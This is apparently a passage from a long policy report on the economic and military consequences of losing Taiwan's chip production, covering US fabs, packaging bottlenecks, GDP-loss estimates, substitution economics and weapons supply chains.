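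The Arizona plants could probably keep making chips for a while without Taiwan, but they could not easily grow. Kim says that the first plant gets competitive yields at 4 nm, so its workers have learned to run the process well. Starting a new process is harder, and TSMC relies most on experienced engineers at that stage. They are scarce even in Taiwan, where Global Semi Research says three planned 3 nm phases will likely be delayed to 2028, partly because of a lack of staff. A war that began in early 2027 would come when Arizona's 3 nm plant most needed these engineers, with its machines installed but no working production line.

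Supplies are another weakness. Kim recalls Taiwanese suppliers telling him to come back when TSMC had a third American factory, because until then they would do better to export from Taiwan. His office also lacked the money to support materials makers adequately. When national security officials asked whether $39 billion could free the United States from dependence on China and Taiwan, he said no, and that even $3 trillion might not be enough. According to AZ Big Media's *TSMC revenue jumps 40.8%*, TSMC says it wants an "independent GIGAFAB cluster" in Arizona, which suggests that the plants there are not independent yet.

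### Packaging, substrates and servers

AI processors made in Arizona still have to go to Taiwan for packaging and testing. In January 2026, TSMC was applying for a permit to build an advanced packaging plant in Arizona (Focus Taiwan), and the $100 billion announced in July includes more such plants. None has a published opening date. Until one opens, a war could leave American factories making wafers that no nearby plant could turn into finished AI chips using TSMC's packaging method.

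Packaging is also short in Taiwan. In May, CNAS cited SemiAnalysis's view that supply was "tight but easing", although analysts had cut their forecast for Google's 2026 AI chips from four million to three million because of the shortage. In July, Wei said that tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed Intel's rival packaging method, EMIB-T, because it would let customers buy more of TSMC's wafers. Intel is therefore the most likely replacement for TSMC's packaging, but a chip designed for CoWoS would need a new package design. Wei also doubts that any rival can yet mass-produce packages as large as TSMC's biggest, which cover five times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once.

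Other steps rely on Taiwan too. A packaged chip sits on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects it to the rest of the computer. Unimicron of Taiwan is one of the largest makers, and Ibiden of Japan is an important alternative. Taiwanese companies also build many of the servers. AMD relies on Wistron and Inventec as well as Wiwynn, according to Hsiao's article for the Council on Foreign Relations.

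The times in the table are rough estimates, based on how long companies take to build and approve comparable plants.

| Step | Taiwan's role | Main alternatives | Time to replace most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | TSMC packages nearly every major AI chip | Intel; TSMC's planned Arizona plants | Two to four years |
| Ordinary packaging and testing | Companies such as Advanced Semiconductor Engineering | Plants in Southeast Asia and China | Months, where plants have space |
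| Substrates | Unimicron and other makers | Ibiden and other Japanese makers | One to three years |
| Server assembly | Wistron, Wiwynn, Inventec and others | The same companies' plants abroad | Months to a year |

Server assembly should be the easiest step to move, because it needs workers and floor space more than rare machines. Taiwanese companies have already started moving it, and in 2025 Nvidia announced plans for server plants in Texas with Foxconn and Wistron. In the first years after a cut-off, though, these plants could probably build more servers than they had processors for.

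## How much damage a cut-off would do to the economy

The main estimates put the first-year cost of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan at roughly 2.5 to 5 percent of world GDP, and of a US-China war at 8 to 10 percent. The chips themselves are worth far less. At its latest quarterly rate, TSMC earns about $187 billion a year, or 0.17 percent of world GDP. The estimates therefore depend mostly on how well other industries could manage with fewer chips, and economists disagree about that.

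### The main estimates

Bloomberg Economics, the research arm of the news company, publishes the most widely quoted figures. In its February 2026 version, reprinted by Insurance Journal (2026), a year of war would cost the world $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 percent of GDP, and a year-long blockade without a war would cost 5.3 percent. The United States would lose 6.6 percent of its GDP in the war and 3.2 percent in the blockade, and China would lose 11 and 8.9 percent. An earlier version, from January 2024, put the war at $10 trillion, according to The Columbian. The newest version, from four months after the February one, is lower by a percentage point or more for the world and by about four points for China. *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) reports a fall in world GDP of more than 8 percent, with Germany losing about 14 percent and the United States and China about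 half that.

Bloomberg's economists model chip shortages, lost trade and falling financial markets. From 2024 factory capacity, they estimate that losing Taiwan would remove 62 percent of the world's cutting-edge logic chips and 31 percent of the less advanced ones. They assume that output in industries that use chips falls in line with supply. In their blockade scenario, production of phones and similar electronics drops by 60 percent, and production of cars and home electronics by 30 percent. In their war scenario, China also stops exporting its older chips, and factories elsewhere run short of materials and packaging. Production outside China then falls by 75 percent for advanced electronics and 65 percent for the other industries. The economists estimate the effect on suppliers, such as metal producers, with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others.

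*The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, published in 2022 by the American research firm Rhodium Group, simply adds up the business that a blockade would interrupt and gets well over $2 trillion a year. Up to $1.6 trillion of that is revenue of companies that use Taiwanese chips in phones, computers, cars and other products. The rest is mainly Taiwan's other trade ($565 billion) and Chinese trade that would lose its bank financing ($270 billion).

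Rhodium's analysts present their figure as lost revenue, not lost GDP. The two differ because a phone maker's revenue includes the cost of parts, which its suppliers also count as revenue. The analysts call the total a floor because it leaves out sanctions, fighting and knock-on effects. But they also assumed that revenue would fall in proportion to the share of chips that come from TSMC, which could overstate the loss because it leaves companies no way to find other chips.

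Lin Jones and fellow staff economists at the US International Trade Commission calculated in 2023 that a major disruption of the chip trade with Taiwan would raise the price American producers pay for logic chips by 59 percent, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank. Taiwan makes 44 percent of US logic chip imports, and American factories could raise their output by 5 percent at most.

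A 59 percent rise in chip prices would raise total costs by only 0.6 percent for a company that spends 1 percent of its costs on chips. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) gives a rough idea of the effect on the whole economy. It estimates that a 50 percent tariff on imported chips, under which buyers pay more but can still get them, would cost 0.4 percent of American GDP in the first year. That is an eighth of what Bloomberg expects from a blockade.

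The chip industry's own estimates are among the highest. The Semiconductor Industry Association's 2021 study, the source of McCallion's $490 billion loss for electronics makers, estimated that Taiwanese chip companies would lose only $42 billion in the same one-year halt (Taipei Times, 2021). Electronics makers would therefore lose about $12 for every dollar the chip companies lost. In 2022 the association commissioned a confidential report for its members, which Mickle's New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, made public. The report predicted an 11 percent fall in American output, more than three times Bloomberg's figure for a blockade. The association was lobbying for subsidies at the time, though a confidential report would have been of little use for that.

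The Institute for Economics and Peace, which publishes on the site Vision of Humanity, estimates that a war would cost $10 trillion, the same as Bloomberg's figure. It estimates that a blockade would cost $2.7 trillion, about half of Bloomberg's figure.

| Estimate | What it measures | How users of chips respond | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, blockade | World GDP | Output falls in line with chip supply | −5.3% | One year |
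| Bloomberg, war | World GDP | The same, with fewer chips | −9.6% in February, more than −8% in June 2026 | One year |
| Rhodium Group, blockade | Revenue and trade at risk | Revenue falls in line with TSMC's share of chips | Over $2 trillion | A year's business at the start of a blockade |
| US International Trade Commission staff | Price of logic chips in the United States | Buyers pay more | +59% | No path over time |
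| Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021 | Revenue of electronics makers | Production stops for lack of chips | −$490 billion | One year |

### Chips, sanctions and sea lanes

Only part of the $10 trillion comes from losing chips, and the lag-and-rollback argument concerns only that part. Bloomberg's economists attribute most of the 5.3 percent loss in a blockade to chips and a smaller part to trade tensions between China and the United States and its allies, which they model as tariffs. The loss in a war is 4.3 percentage points larger, partly because the chip shortage is deeper. The economists count only the larger of the trade shock and the chip shock in each industry, so nobody can split the total exactly. On their assumptions, chips account for somewhat less than 5.3 percent, or up to about $5.8 trillion, in a blockade.

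Closing sea lanes would do little damage by itself. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (Veetil and Vemmarath, 2026) models the simultaneous closure of the Strait of Malacca, the Korea Strait and the waters between Taiwan and the Philippines. World GDP falls by about 0.4 percent in the model, because most ships can take a longer route. Taiwan's chip exports are unaffected because they leave by air. The model covers only goods that producers buy from one another, and it assumes that ports stay open. Bloomberg's war scenario includes damage to port capacity in China, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia, so its trade losses are larger.

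The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and Rhodium Group estimated that full sanctions on China by the Group of Seven rich democracies would cost $3 trillion, Magnier reported in the South China Morning Post. That figure counts trade and financial flows at risk, so it cannot be added directly to Bloomberg's GDP losses.

Financial markets would probably react before any factory ran out of chips. *Scared Strait*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the effects on production would appear more slowly and would match the financial ones only after a blockade, combat or a similar disruption. Bloomberg's economists assume a market shock about as severe as the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but warn that the actual shock could be worse because share prices now depend heavily on hopes for AI.

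### Why a cheap input can cause a large loss

Hulten's theorem holds that when a small shock makes one industry less productive, total output falls by the size of the shock multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee 2025) gives the example of oil. If oil producers become 1 percent less efficient and oil sales are 2 percent of GDP, output falls by 0.02 percent. The length of the supply chain and the number of industries that use the product do not matter. By this rule, losing all of TSMC's production would reduce world GDP by 0.17 percent, about a thirtieth of Bloomberg's estimate for a blockade.

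The theorem assumes competitive markets, in which companies buy chips until the last one is worth only its price to them. A small shortage takes away the least valuable uses. A large one also takes away uses worth far more than the chip's price, such as in a controller without which a $30,000 car cannot leave the factory.

Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi therefore extended the theorem to large shocks. In their account, the damage depends on how much a product's share of spending rises as it becomes scarcer. Oil sales rose from 2 percent of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8 percent in 1980, so an oil shock of the same size would have done almost four times as much harm in 1980 as in 1972. The share rises most when buyers cannot easily replace the product, because they then pay much higher prices for what is left.

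Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If chips become 1 percent more expensive relative to other inputs, companies use σ percent fewer of them relative to those inputs. When σ is zero, every product needs a fixed number of chips, and output falls in line with the chip supply. A standard formula gives the output of an industry that spends a share *s* of its costs on chips and receives a fraction *q* of its usual number:

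output = (*s* × *q*^(−*k*) + 1 − *s*)^(−1/*k*), where *k* = (1 − σ) ÷ σ

The table applies the formula to an industry that spends 1 percent of its costs on chips.

| Fall in chip supply | Hulten's theorem | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 20% |
| 30% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 11% | 30% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 33% | 49% | 60% |

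Hulten's theorem estimates the damage from small shortages well unless substitution is completely impossible, but it is badly wrong for a 60 percent shortage if the elasticity of substitution is 0.1 or less. At an elasticity of 0.1, a 30 percent cut in chip supply raises chips from 1 percent of the industry's costs to about 20 percent, a much sharper rise than oil's in the 1970s.

Bloomberg's economists in effect assume no substitution (σ = 0). This hardly matters for phones unless substitution is fairly easy, since a 60 percent shortage is very damaging even at σ = 0.1. It matters a great deal for cars, because at σ = 0.1 Bloomberg's 30 percent shortage of older chips would reduce car output by 2.3 percent instead of 30 percent. In the war scenario, the shortage of older chips reaches 65 percent, and the choice of σ matters less.

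Bloomberg's 62 percent figure also leaves out spare capacity at factories in other countries. If Taiwan makes about 510,000 of the world's million wafers a month at 7 nm and below, and factories elsewhere could make another 150,000, the shortfall would be about 36 percent. The 150,000 is a generous assumption, and the extra production could begin only after engineers had moved the chip designs to those factories.

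How governments and chipmakers divide the remaining chips could matter as much as how many there are. Suppose σ is 0.1 and chips are 30 percent short. If every company loses 30 percent of its chips, output falls by 2.3 percent. If half the companies lose nothing and the other half lose 60 percent, output falls by an average of 17 percent. Leonard describes an exercise in which European officials imagined that Taiwan's chip exports had halved. They were confident that their economies would survive, until the delegates representing Taipei and Washington told them that the United States would get all the chips, because Taiwan depends on American military support.

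The formula can also err in the other direction, because it describes an economy that has already adjusted. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks (2025)* argues that economists cannot use such models to forecast the first weeks or months just by lowering σ. In the first weeks, a factory has the parts it ordered and the designs it already uses. Over a year or two, companies can redesign products and port chips, so σ rises with time. The sceptics' case is therefore stronger for the second or third year than for the first.

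### Germany without Russian gas

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany had the same argument about whether to stop buying Russian gas, which made up about 55 percent of its supply. In March, a group of economists estimated that an immediate cut-off would cost 1 to 3 percent of GDP in the first year. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6 to 12 percent. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germans knowingly wanted to destroy their whole economy. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called the use of such mathematical models irresponsible, and his government kept buying the gas.

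Russia then stopped the gas itself, reducing flows through the main pipeline in June and ending them in August. Explosions destroyed the pipeline in September. German GDP still grew by almost 2 percent in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann compared the result with the forecasts in *The Power of Substitution* (2023). Gas use fell by about 20 percent, and production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20 percent. But these losses did not spread, and total industrial production hardly changed. Some customers of the affected factories bought from abroad instead.

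Moll and Schularick helped make the March forecast, so they were judging their own work, but public GDP figures rule out a 12 percent collapse. Their explanation uses the same formula, in which a 20 percent cut in gas lowers output by 20 percent if σ is zero but by 2.7 percent if σ is 0.05. The lesson they draw for a future crisis over Taiwan is that market economies can adapt far better than people expect.

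Germany's experience supports the sceptics where other suppliers can fill most of the gap. Germany lost more than half of its gas supply but had to cut its use by only 20 percent, because it could buy from other countries, including liquefied gas from the United States. If it had found no replacement, the formula with σ at 0.05 would give a 43 percent fall in output. Substitution between inputs reduced the damage, but the new suppliers reduced it much more.

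Chips are harder to replace than gas. A power plant can burn gas from Texas instead of Siberia, but a chip from Samsung does not fit a circuit board designed for one from TSMC. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) makes this point and adds that companies cannot easily stockpile chips. Germany could also import finished goods from countries that still had cheap gas, whereas every country would lose the same chips at once if Taiwan's factories stopped.

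Tarek Hassan, an economist at Boston University, agreed that the German study's predictions had come true but stressed that good policy was essential. In *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (2023), he points out that such predictions also assume that prices can still rise and give people a reason to economize. In a war over Taiwan, governments would probably ration chips and ban exports. That could protect hospitals and armies, but it could also cause the uneven shortages that make the total loss larger.

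### Shortages that have already happened

The car-chip shortage of 2021 is the largest recent test of how losing chip supplies affects an economy. European car production fell by about 13 percent that year, with drops of nearly 20 percent in Germany and more than 25 percent in Italy, according to Rhodium Group. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that carmakers worldwide built 7.7 million fewer vehicles than planned, which cost them $210 billion in revenue. The Biden administration cited an estimate that the shortage took about one percentage point off American GDP growth, which was still almost 6 percent.

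World chip sales rose by about a quarter in 2021, yet carmakers ran short. They had lost their place at the foundries early in the pandemic, and some of the missing parts, which can sell for a few cents each, were made on old production lines that nobody was expanding. Tesla rewrote its software to work with different microcontrollers, and General Motors sold cars without heated seats, but these substitutions were not enough to prevent a large drop in car output.

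Nexperia shows the same weakness in an even simpler product. The Dutch company, which has a Chinese owner, makes diodes and transistors that carmakers use by the hundred in every vehicle. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over its management because it feared the owner would move technology and production to China. In October China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package about 70 percent of its chips. Within weeks, Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut it in the United States and Canada. China began to allow exports for civilian use in November, and the Dutch government suspended its September order.

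Nexperia's European factories kept making wafers during the dispute but could not get most of them packaged. American AI companies would be in a similar position if TSMC's Arizona plants still depended on Taiwan for packaging when a war began.

These cases partly support the sceptics. Neither shortage became a general economic crisis, and a few weeks of diplomacy eased the Nexperia dispute. But older chips were the ones that ran short, which undermines the idea that the world can safely fall back on them. The cases support Campanella and Haigh, who see the danger in legacy chips, more than those who worry only about the newest ones.

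Bloomberg's analysts estimate that Taiwan supplies about 18 percent of the chips carmakers need, and that losing them would put up to 1.9 million German vehicles at risk in 2026. They expect that number to fall to about one million by 2030 as production of advanced chips grows in the United States and Europe. Most chips in electric cars are made at 28 nm or above and are easier to replace than the 5 nm chips used for automated driving.

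Earthquakes have done much less harm. *Taiwan—The Silicon Island* (Jones and Krulikowski, 2024) reports 96 catastrophic earthquakes in Taiwan since 1900. The worst recent one, in 1999, caused $10 billion of damage across the economy, but the chip factories were running again within weeks. TSMC reported a loss of about NT$3 billion, less than half a percent of that quarter's revenue, after a strong earthquake in April 2024, and about NT$5.3 billion after another in January 2025. Droughts are a slower threat, and Taiwan has already had to ration water, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. These events show how quickly intact factories can restart when power, suppliers and engineers are all available, which would not be the case in a war.

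The Gulf war of 2026 tested Taiwan's energy supply. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz at the end of February, and ship transits fell 96 percent between February and March. Before the war, Taiwan bought about a third of its liquefied gas from Qatar and stored less than two weeks' supply. Qatar also produced about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers. In July, Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, warned that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economic ministry replied that its chip supply chain was resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026).

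TSMC's results support the ministry so far. Its revenue rose from nearly $40.2 billion in the second quarter to $46.7 billion in the third, which would have been very unlikely if its factories had lacked gas or helium for long. Veetil and Vemmarath's model shows much greater damage, with Taiwan losing 7.9 percent of GDP if Hormuz, the Suez Canal and the southern entrance to the Red Sea all closed. But the model leaves out reserves and the savings that higher prices encourage, and they do not offer its figures as forecasts. A blockade would be harder to withstand than the Gulf war, because Taiwan could not replace lost Qatari gas with supplies from Australia or the United States.

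### How long the losses would last

None of the main estimates covers the world economy throughout a rollback. Bloomberg's economists assume a year of war or blockade for simplicity, although they think a war would more plausibly last a few months. They expect stocks of chips to run out within weeks of a blockade. If the factories survived, exports could restart once the blockade ended, though idle factories might need months to resume production. They do not estimate how long recovery would take if the factories were destroyed. Rhodium's analysts made no assumption about recovery. The 2021 industry study estimated the cost of a one-year halt and the time needed to build replacement factories, but not the losses while they were being built.

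A single damaged factory can recover quickly. In March 2021, during the chip shortage, a fire destroyed equipment at a plant owned by Renesas, a Japanese maker of car chips. Production was back to its earlier level in about three months. Toolmakers and other chip companies helped, but they could not do the same for dozens of factories at once.

The total damage depends heavily on how long recovery takes. Suppose the loss begins at Bloomberg's 5.3 percent of world GDP and shrinks steadily to nothing. If that takes one year, the total is about $2.9 trillion. If it takes three years, the minimum that the industry study gave for replacing Taiwan's foundries, the total is $8.7 trillion, and over Breckenfeld's decade it is $29 trillion. A short technology lag would reduce these sums only if it also shortened the time needed to restore the volume of chips.

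GDP also measures the harm imperfectly. If a household keeps its phone for two more years because it cannot buy a new one, GDP falls by the price of a phone, but the household still has a working phone. A long shortage would therefore be easier for consumers to bear than the fall in GDP suggests. The people who would have made and sold the new phones would still lose income, and the losses would be worst in places such as South Korea, where Bloomberg estimated in February that a war would shrink the economy by 23 percent.

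## Whether the loss would decide a military contest

Losing TSMC would probably not decide a war by itself. American weapons mostly contain chips several generations old, and armed forces could keep running AI on the processors already in data centres. Replacing bombs and missiles during a long war would be harder, because making them requires ordinary chips and packaging from Asia. The loss would also more than halve other countries' lead over China in advanced chip capacity and bring China almost level in older chips.

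### Which chips weapons contain

The American armed forces depend mostly on old chips. According to *Microelectronics* (2024), a paper by the retired US Air Force general Weatherington, most of the parts they need to keep existing weapons working are ordinary commercial ones from the last decade. A guidance computer or a military radio does one narrow job, so it doesn't need the kind of processor that runs a new phone. Weapons also stay in service for decades, long after chipmakers have moved to newer chips.

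*The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge*, by Bean and Kuehn, reports that many chips in today's weapons are older than those in the 8-bit Nintendo games console of the 1980s. The F-16 fighter and the Tomahawk cruise missile still use such chips, which have proved reliable in heat, pressure and radiation that commercial chips can't tolerate. An industry expert told the trade publication I-Connect007 that defence buyers prefer to stay at least one generation behind.

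Victoria Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, led an official review by 27 experts. Its report, *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman 2023), found that commercial off-the-shelf parts make up the vast majority of the microelectronics in Pentagon systems. The military orders custom chips only as a last resort.

The Pentagon has approved "trusted" suppliers for its most sensitive chips, and their factories follow extra rules to keep designs secret. It started the Trusted Foundry programme in 2004 with IBM as the only manufacturer (Blessing, 2025, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*). GlobalFoundries later took over IBM's factories and the Pentagon's work. When it stopped developing chips newer than 12 nm in 2018, the Pentagon no longer had guaranteed access to the newest chips. In 2023 the Pentagon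 signed a ten-year contract with GlobalFoundries for chips at 12 nm and older. The next year it gave Intel $3 billion through its Secure Enclave programme to supply newer ones.

These American factories would survive the loss of Taiwan, but they make few of the military's chips. Coleman's panel found that the Pentagon buys the vast majority of its chips from companies other than the trusted suppliers.

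The military also has needs that its old factories cannot meet. The Air Force wanted small GPS receivers that could pick up a stronger, encrypted signal and resist jamming. The programme's studies found no way to build the custom chip with the processes that approved suppliers then offered, even with a different design or looser requirements. Permission to use a commercial foundry took more than two years. This weapon part could not go back to an older process, but GlobalFoundries' 14 nm process, which gained the necessary approvals in 2020 and 2023, is still far older than the processes that would be lost with TSMC.

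| Equipment | Chips it uses | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| JDAM kit, which turns an unguided bomb into a satellite-guided one | Ordinary commercial chips | A supply chain that runs largely through the Pacific |
| F-16, Tomahawk | Some very old designs | Few remaining makers, partly secondary markets |
| New military GPS receivers | A custom chip beyond what trusted suppliers offered in the late 2010s | A commercial foundry |
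| F-35 | Hundreds of chips, some of them reprogrammable | Taiwan's TSMC and UMC, among others |
| Military AI | Very large numbers of the newest commercial chips | Mostly foreign-owned factories abroad |

The sceptics are right that weapons mostly contain older chips. Alephnerd's ranges of 28 to 90 nm for most weapons and 14 to 22 nm for more demanding ones are consistent with what the military's own experts describe, although none of these sources gives a percentage for each node. Older chips can still come from Taiwan, however. The F-35 contains chips from UMC, a Taiwanese company that makes none at the leading edge.

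### Replacing weapons in a long war

The military buys only a small share of chips. Weapons account for about 1 percent of American demand, according to Pentagon slides published by NDIA, a defence industry association. Bean and Kuehn cite estimates that worldwide military and aerospace chip sales in 2023 were $6.84 billion to $25 billion, or 1.3 to 4.7 percent of all chip sales. Even if the world lost the factories of both Taiwan and China, and the remaining factories could meet only 40 percent of foundry demand, they would still have several times the capacity that weapons need.

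Weapons makers could still run short, because they need particular chips and a missile that lacks one part is unusable. Weatherington's example is the JDAM, which contains no cutting-edge chips. A disruption in the Pacific would nevertheless affect much of its supply chain, and he expects the United States would then have very little ability to rebuild its stocks. The country could run out of munitions fairly early in a war, while damaged radars and aircraft waited for spare parts.

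American plants do less than 5 percent of the world's outsourced chip packaging and testing, according to CSIS's *Semiconductors and National Defense*, and most of the work happens in Taiwan, China and Singapore. A chip made in a trusted factory in New York may therefore still cross the Pacific to be packaged before it goes into a bomb.

Weatherington does not estimate how many JDAM kits American companies could build from the parts they have. He says the Pentagon itself has not worked out which components of which weapons a disruption would affect. Commercial buyers have a similar problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, based on a US Commerce Department survey of companies about Chinese-made older chips, found that users had limited knowledge of their supply. Without knowing which parts would have to be replaced, nobody can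 be confident that a rollback would supply weapons makers.

The length of the war matters more than the size of the technology lag. In a war lasting a few weeks, both sides would fight with weapons they had already built, because making and packaging a new chip takes four or five months. In a two-year war, a government could order a factory to give military chips priority and pay to have a simple design ported, which would take about half a year. The worst period would come after stocks of parts ran out and before replacements arrived.

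Chips made from materials other than silicon would create a separate difficulty. Alephnerd thought China was the vulnerable side in gallium nitride, which weapons makers use in radar and power electronics. The United States is in a fairly good position to manufacture such chips. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) reports that the Pentagon has helped build up a group of firms that make them and has numerous suppliers. But China produces 98 percent of the world's gallium, according to *Warfighter Advantage* (2025), a report by students at the US National Defense University's Eisenhower School. Beijing began restricting gallium exports in 2023. A war with China could stop that supply even if every factory in Taiwan kept running.

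### AI in the war with Iran

The fact that missiles use older chips does not answer Legend2440's objection that a new war would depend on AI. Kreps writes that commercial AI has become integral to intelligence, cyber operations and military planning. The National Academies committee expects whoever controls the AI supply chain to have a significant advantage in future conflicts, and says many new defence technologies need very large volumes of the most advanced chips.

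The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, gives some evidence. American forces used Maven, a Palantir system that helps commanders find and choose targets. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a commercial language model from Anthropic. So AI run in data centres already plays a part in large military operations.

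But such a system does not need a steady supply of new chips. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a model must process 10 million tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) to analyse each target, and that one H100 handles 1,000 tokens a second. Analysing a thousand targets a day would then take about 120 H100s. The largest American AI data centre has the equivalent of more than a million. Even if the real requirement were a hundred times higher, the armed forces could take over a small part of an existing data centre and use it for years.

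The Iran war is also weak evidence that AI decides wars between equals, since Iran is much weaker than the United States or China. Faster targeting did not prevent serious errors. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and Newsweek cites press reports that blame ignored warnings, too much reliance on AI and outdated intelligence, which a faster chip would not have updated. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

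An army that finds targets faster also uses up munitions faster, so Maven makes Weatherington's problem worse. Hitting 1,000 targets takes at least 1,000 munitions, and replacing each guided one requires a factory to supply more ordinary chips.

A long interruption would mainly hurt the development of better AI. The National Academies committee gives the example of the supercomputer that Microsoft decided to build in about 2018, which later supported ChatGPT. If the Pentagon had wanted to build something similar with its own chips, its security rules would have limited it to 90 nm, the most advanced process in the trusted programme at the time. Nobody suggests a rollback that deep, but a military that could run today's models and not train much better ones would increasingly lose ground over the years to a rival that could do both.

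### Drones

Legend2440 also expected a new war to depend on drones with high-end AI chips. A drone has to recognise a target with its onboard processor, because the enemy can jam its radio link. Such a processor doesn't need the newest manufacturing process. Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and drones, contains a processor that Samsung makes at 8 nm in South Korea, so losing TSMC would not stop its production.

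The number of wafers needed is also small. Suppose an army wanted a million autonomous drones a year, each with a processor of 450 square millimetres, which is large for a drone. With one defect per ten square centimetres, a wafer would yield about 100 working chips, so a million drones would need 10,000 wafers a year, or about 830 a month. Ten million drones would need 8,300 a month, less than 6 percent of the 150,000 that might be free outside Taiwan.

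The parts around the processor are a bigger risk. Drone motors use rare-earth magnets, and China makes 92 percent of them, according to Weatherington. For drones, alephnerd's reply holds if only TSMC is lost, but a war with China would cut off much more than TSMC. Taiwan's government is investing in drones. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Taiwan is betting on its technology, "from advanced chips to drone swarms", to deter Beijing.

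### What each side would have left

Sceptics usually measure the loss of TSMC against the present, as a return to the technology of a few years ago. In a war, what matters is how each side's strength compares with the other's. Suppose the countries outside China have *A* units of chip capacity and China has *C*. If they lose a share *a* of theirs and China loses a share *c*, their advantage becomes

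(*A* ÷ *C*) × (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

When both lose the same share, the advantage does not change, however large the loss. When China loses a smaller share, it shrinks.

Taiwan can process roughly 510,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below, China 60,000 and other countries 430,000. At 28 nm and above, Taiwan has about 30 percent of capacity, China 33 percent and other countries 37 percent. The table compares China with the countries outside it in each case.

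| Case | Advantage at 7 nm and below | Advantage at 28 nm and above |
|---|---|---|
| Today, with Taiwan's factories running | 16 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Taiwan's factories stop, and China loses the same share of its own | 16 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Taiwan's factories stop, and China keeps all of its own | 7 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| China captures Taiwan's factories and runs them all | 0.75 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |

These ratios are based on factories and don't account for who buys their chips. Also, much of the capacity outside China belongs to Samsung in South Korea, which a wider war could reach.

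A loss that cuts both sides' forces by the same proportion can still favour one side. Suppose one country has 10,000 missiles and needs 8,000 to carry out its plan, while its rival has 5,000 and needs 2,000. If each loses half, the first country still has twice as many missiles, but only the rival has enough for its plan. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would be fighting across the Pacific, which takes more long-range weapons and aircraft than fighting close to home, so an equal shortage could hurt it more than China.

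**China loses less.** This is the most likely case, and China's leaders are preparing for it. Hsiao's article for the Council on Foreign Relations describes a proposed rule against foreign foundries, which would leave Chinese companies with little to lose in Taiwan. China would still be harmed, because its factories use American, Dutch and Japanese machines, and those countries would probably stop supplying parts and service. McCallion quotes a US congressional commission's finding that Chinese companies made only 5.9 percent of the chips used in China in 2020. That share has probably grown, but Chinese phone and computer makers would lose many of their chips.

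China is so far behind in AI computing power that losing less of it than the United States would help China only slowly. Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much as Nvidia in 2026. If Nvidia lost 90 percent of its output and Huawei lost nothing, Nvidia would still produce 2.6 times as much. Huawei would match Nvidia only if Nvidia lost more than 96 percent. A loss that large could happen in the first year, before Nvidia had ported its designs and replaced its Taiwanese packaging.

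Even then, the United States would keep the chips it already had. If Nvidia made nothing after 2026 and Huawei doubled its output every year, Huawei's total production since the start of 2026 would not pass Nvidia's 2026 output until 2030. Some of Nvidia's chips go to other countries, but Huawei might also grow much more slowly than this because it lacks high-bandwidth memory. In a war of one or two years, the United States would keep most of its lead in computing power even if the supply of new chips stopped. The outcome of a ten-year rivalry would depend more on who rebuilt production first.

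China's relative gain would come sooner in older chips. Its factories, all under one government, would have almost as much capacity at 28 nm and above as all countries outside China and Taiwan combined. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's association, argues that this capacity is growing faster than world demand and displacing investment elsewhere. SIA has an interest in tariffs and subsidies, but TrendForce's forecast of a growing Chinese share supports its claim about growth.

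### If China captured the factories

In 2021 Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, told the Financial Times that the United States was 110 miles from going from "two generations ahead to maybe two generations behind". That is roughly the width of the Taiwan Strait. Work reasoned that if China took over TSMC, China would own the world's best chipmaking processes, and the United States would have to rely on Intel, which then trailed TSMC by about two generations.

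Part of this fear is outdated because Intel and Samsung now make 2 nm-class chips. Even if China ran TSMC's factories perfectly, the United States would be about level by launch date and about a generation behind by density. But China would lead in quantity, with about 570,000 of the world's million wafers a month at 7 nm and below, and its share of older chips would rise to 63 percent.

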